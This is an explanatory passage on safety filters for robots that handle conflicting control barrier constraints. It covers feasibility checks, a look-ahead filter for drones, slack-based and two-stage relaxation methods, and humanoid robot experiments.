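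Neither run tests a conflict between the two functions. Both constraints limit the rate of change of the same quantity E, which is 1 on the inner ellipse and 2 on the outer one. They require 1 − E ≤ Ė ≤ 2 − E, a range that is never empty. At the state the second run found, the inputs cannot satisfy the outer ellipse's constraint even on its own, because it needs a contribution of about 5.96 and they can supply at most 5.6.

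The number of cubes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2026), in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, avoid the grid by checking only the corners of a region. This does not work for every system. In their counterexample, x is the state, u lies between 0 and 10, and the constraints are

(x − 4)²u ≤ 10 − x and u ≥ x.

At x = 0, u = 0.5 satisfies both constraints, and at x = 3, u = 3 satisfies both. At x = 1.5, they require u ≤ 1.36 and u ≥ 1.5, so no value of u works.

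Corner checks are sufficient when every Lgφᵢ is constant and every bᵢ is a concave function of the state, as with linear dynamics, linear requirements and linear gains. A weighted average of the corner controls then works at every state between the corners, as in the triangle method of Strong and colleagues. If Lgφᵢ varies, corner checks can still be sufficient under further conditions on its shape and on the corner controls. One version uses a single linear program to look for one control that works at every corner. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing the test is inconclusive. Even a pass doesn't show that the state stays inside the region.

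For systems with polynomial equations, the sum-of-squares method from the previous section extends to several functions. *Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions* (Clark, 2021) uses it to verify multiple barrier constraints. *Verification and Synthesis of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combines it with Farkas' lemma to find a barrier function and a Lyapunov function that never conflict, with or without input limits. Its examples are a toy system and a quadrotor. A safe region with a complicated shape needs polynomials of very high degree, which makes the computation large and numerically unreliable.

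The humanoid problem is far larger than any of these examples. With 19 spheres on the body, 50 obstacles and 29 pairs of body parts that could hit each other, it has 979 energy functions and 478,731 pairs of boundaries that might meet. Chen and colleagues therefore do not try to guarantee that a control always exists.

### Acting before the margin runs out

A filter can also monitor the joint margin while the machine runs. Yang and He predict this margin one time step ahead for nine candidate commands, ranging from the filter's usual output to the command with the largest current margin. If any candidates keep the predicted margin above a threshold, the method picks the one among them closest to the usual output. Otherwise, it picks the candidate with the largest predicted margin.

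In one test, a drone must stay within 500 m of two radio stations 200 m apart. It is about 450 m from both and flying away from them at 20.45 m/s. It can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² along each axis, and the nominal control accelerates it away at 2 m/s². The current margin is 12 m/s², so an ordinary filter permits this control. Half a second later, the margin would be −0.19 m/s².

At that later state, the drone could still satisfy either constraint alone by braking and swerving towards the corresponding station, but the two swerves point in opposite directions, as in the corner. The look-ahead filter reduces the acceleration to about 0.5 m/s², which leaves a margin of 1.46 m/s².

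Yang and He also simulated four drones that had to keep radio contact while one of them approached a ship. In the harder version, the ordinary filter failed in all 20 trials, 32.0 or 32.5 seconds after the start, because no control satisfied all the constraints. The look-ahead filter first intervened 1 to 2 seconds earlier and completed all 20. In an easier version, it never changed a command. Looking one step ahead gives no guarantee for later steps, and a faster or less agile machine may be unable to avoid a conflict by the time the prediction shows it.

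### What to do when no control is left

A filter must still send a command to the motors when its constraints conflict. The simplest implementation passes the nominal control through unchanged, which removes all protection just when several obstacles are close.

The relaxed safe set algorithm of Chen and colleagues adds a slack variable sᵢ ≥ 0 to each active constraint and penalises it:

minimise ‖u − u0‖² + ½Σqᵢsᵢ² subject to φ̇ᵢ ≤ −ηᵢ + sᵢ.

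The weights qᵢ set the importance of safety relative to the task. The actuator limits remain in the program without slack because the motors cannot exceed them.

The projected safe set algorithm works in two stages. The first ignores the nominal control u0 and finds the smallest slacks sᵢ that allow the relaxed constraints to be satisfied, by minimising ½Σsᵢ² over all permitted controls. The second fixes these slacks and chooses the control closest to u0 that satisfies the relaxed constraints. The second stage always has a solution because the control from the first stage satisfies them.

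The two methods give different results for a single input u with nominal control 3 and the constraints u ≤ −1 and u ≥ 1. The nominal control violates only the first constraint, by 4, so with slack of weight 1 the program minimises (u − 3)² + ½(u + 1)². Setting the derivative to zero gives 3u = 5, or u ≈ 1.67. The two-stage method first minimises ½(u + 1)² + ½(1 − u)², which gives u = 0 and a slack of 1 for each constraint. The relaxed constraints are then u ≤ 0 and u ≥ 0, which leave only u = 0.

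| Response | Control u | Violation of u ≤ −1 | Violation of u ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the nominal control through | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Slack, weight 1 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 0 |
| Slack, weight 10 | 0.27 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Two stages | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A slack weight that works for one nominal control can be too small for another. If the nominal control is 30 instead of 3, a slack weight of 10 gives u ≈ 4.2, while the two-stage method still gives u = 0.

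As the previous section noted, slack can also violate a constraint that the filter could have met. If u ≤ −1 is the only constraint, the weight is 10 and the nominal control is 3, the result is −0.33, although −1 would satisfy the constraint. The two-stage method finds zero slack and returns −1, the ordinary projection. Penalizing s instead of s² would also return −1 if the weight is at least 8. With both constraints present, however, that penalty gives u = 1, which puts the whole violation on one of them.

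The two-stage method still requires choosing which constraints matter most. Chen and colleagues weight all violations equally, but suggest giving more weight to a powerful limb or to a constraint close to being violated. If violating u ≤ −1 counts three times as much as violating u ≥ 1, the first stage gives u = −0.5.

For the wrist between the shelves, the first stage sets v = 0 and leaves motion parallel to the shelves free. The second stage then follows the nominal control in those directions, so the wrist can slide out if the task controller commands that motion. If the task controller only commands motion towards a shelf, the wrist stays where it is.

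**A relaxed constraint no longer guarantees invariance.** The theorem for the safe set algorithm requires φ to fall wherever φ ≥ 0, but the relaxed constraint allows φ̇ to be as high as s − η. φ still cannot rise if s ≤ η, as is the case for the wrist. But with s = 0.7 m/s and η = 0.5 m/s, φ can rise at 0.2 m/s and use up a 5 cm margin in a quarter of a second. Neither method limits s in advance. The two-stage method minimises the violation at the current instant, but the resulting motion can lead to a worse conflict later. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot bound the violation once relaxation is necessary.

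### The humanoid experiments

Chen and colleagues compared the three responses on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in eight tasks of 2,000 steps each. In four tasks the robot could move its base, which gave it 20 controllable degrees of freedom, and it faced 10 or 50 spherical obstacles. In the other four the base was fixed, which left 17 degrees of freedom, and there were 5 or 10 obstacles. Two tasks in each group had static obstacles and two had randomly moving ones. The robot's hands, and its base where it could move, had to follow a series of goals. The 19 spheres on its body had to stay at least 5 cm from obstacles, and non-adjacent body parts had to stay at least 1 cm apart.

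The constraints became infeasible more often with more obstacles, with moving obstacles and with a fixed base. Often, the filter that passed the nominal control through had fewer infeasible steps than the other two. The simulation let the robot's limbs pass through obstacles, so under this filter they swung through into empty space, where few constraints were active. The other filters kept the limbs outside the obstacles but close to them. A high feasibility rate is therefore a poor measure of safety in this test.

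Passing the nominal control through led to large constraint violations and a score close to zero for constraint satisfaction. Both relaxation methods did much better. The two-stage method violated the constraints least and kept the robot closer to the required distances, while the slack method with a weight of 10 often followed the goals more closely.

The first result follows partly from the method's design, because the score measures almost the same quantity that the two-stage method minimises at each step. The score for intrusion into the safety margin is more independent evidence. It averages only over cases where a distance was too small, so it measures how deep the intrusions were but not how often they happened. An intrusion of 1 cm scores about 0.6 and one of 2 cm about 0.14.

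Chen and colleagues then tried 54 slack weights between 1 and 900,000 in every task. With a well-chosen weight, slack could match the two-stage method, but the trade-off between safety and tracking varied from task to task. The two-stage method came close to the best trade-off in all eight tasks without tuning.

Passing the nominal control through is also a weak baseline. The simulated robot follows velocity commands exactly, so it could have stopped whenever the constraints conflicted. Stopping cannot cause a collision with a static obstacle, and comparing the relaxation methods with stopping would show how much they add. Independent evidence is also limited. Ghosh and colleagues ran a relaxed version of the safe set algorithm as a baseline, but their table of results for crowded scenes omits it.

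An operator wearing an Apple Vision Pro headset controlled the arms of the real G1 as it handled objects inside a cabinet with a tight opening. The filter treated the cabinet's sides as planes and also had to keep the two arms apart. The operator deliberately made risky movements, and the two-stage filter prevented collisions while relaxing some constraints. In a simulated version, the operator's targets passed through the cabinet walls, but the robot's arms stayed inside. These trials show that the method can run on a real robot in a confined space, but they do not compare it with the other two responses on hardware.
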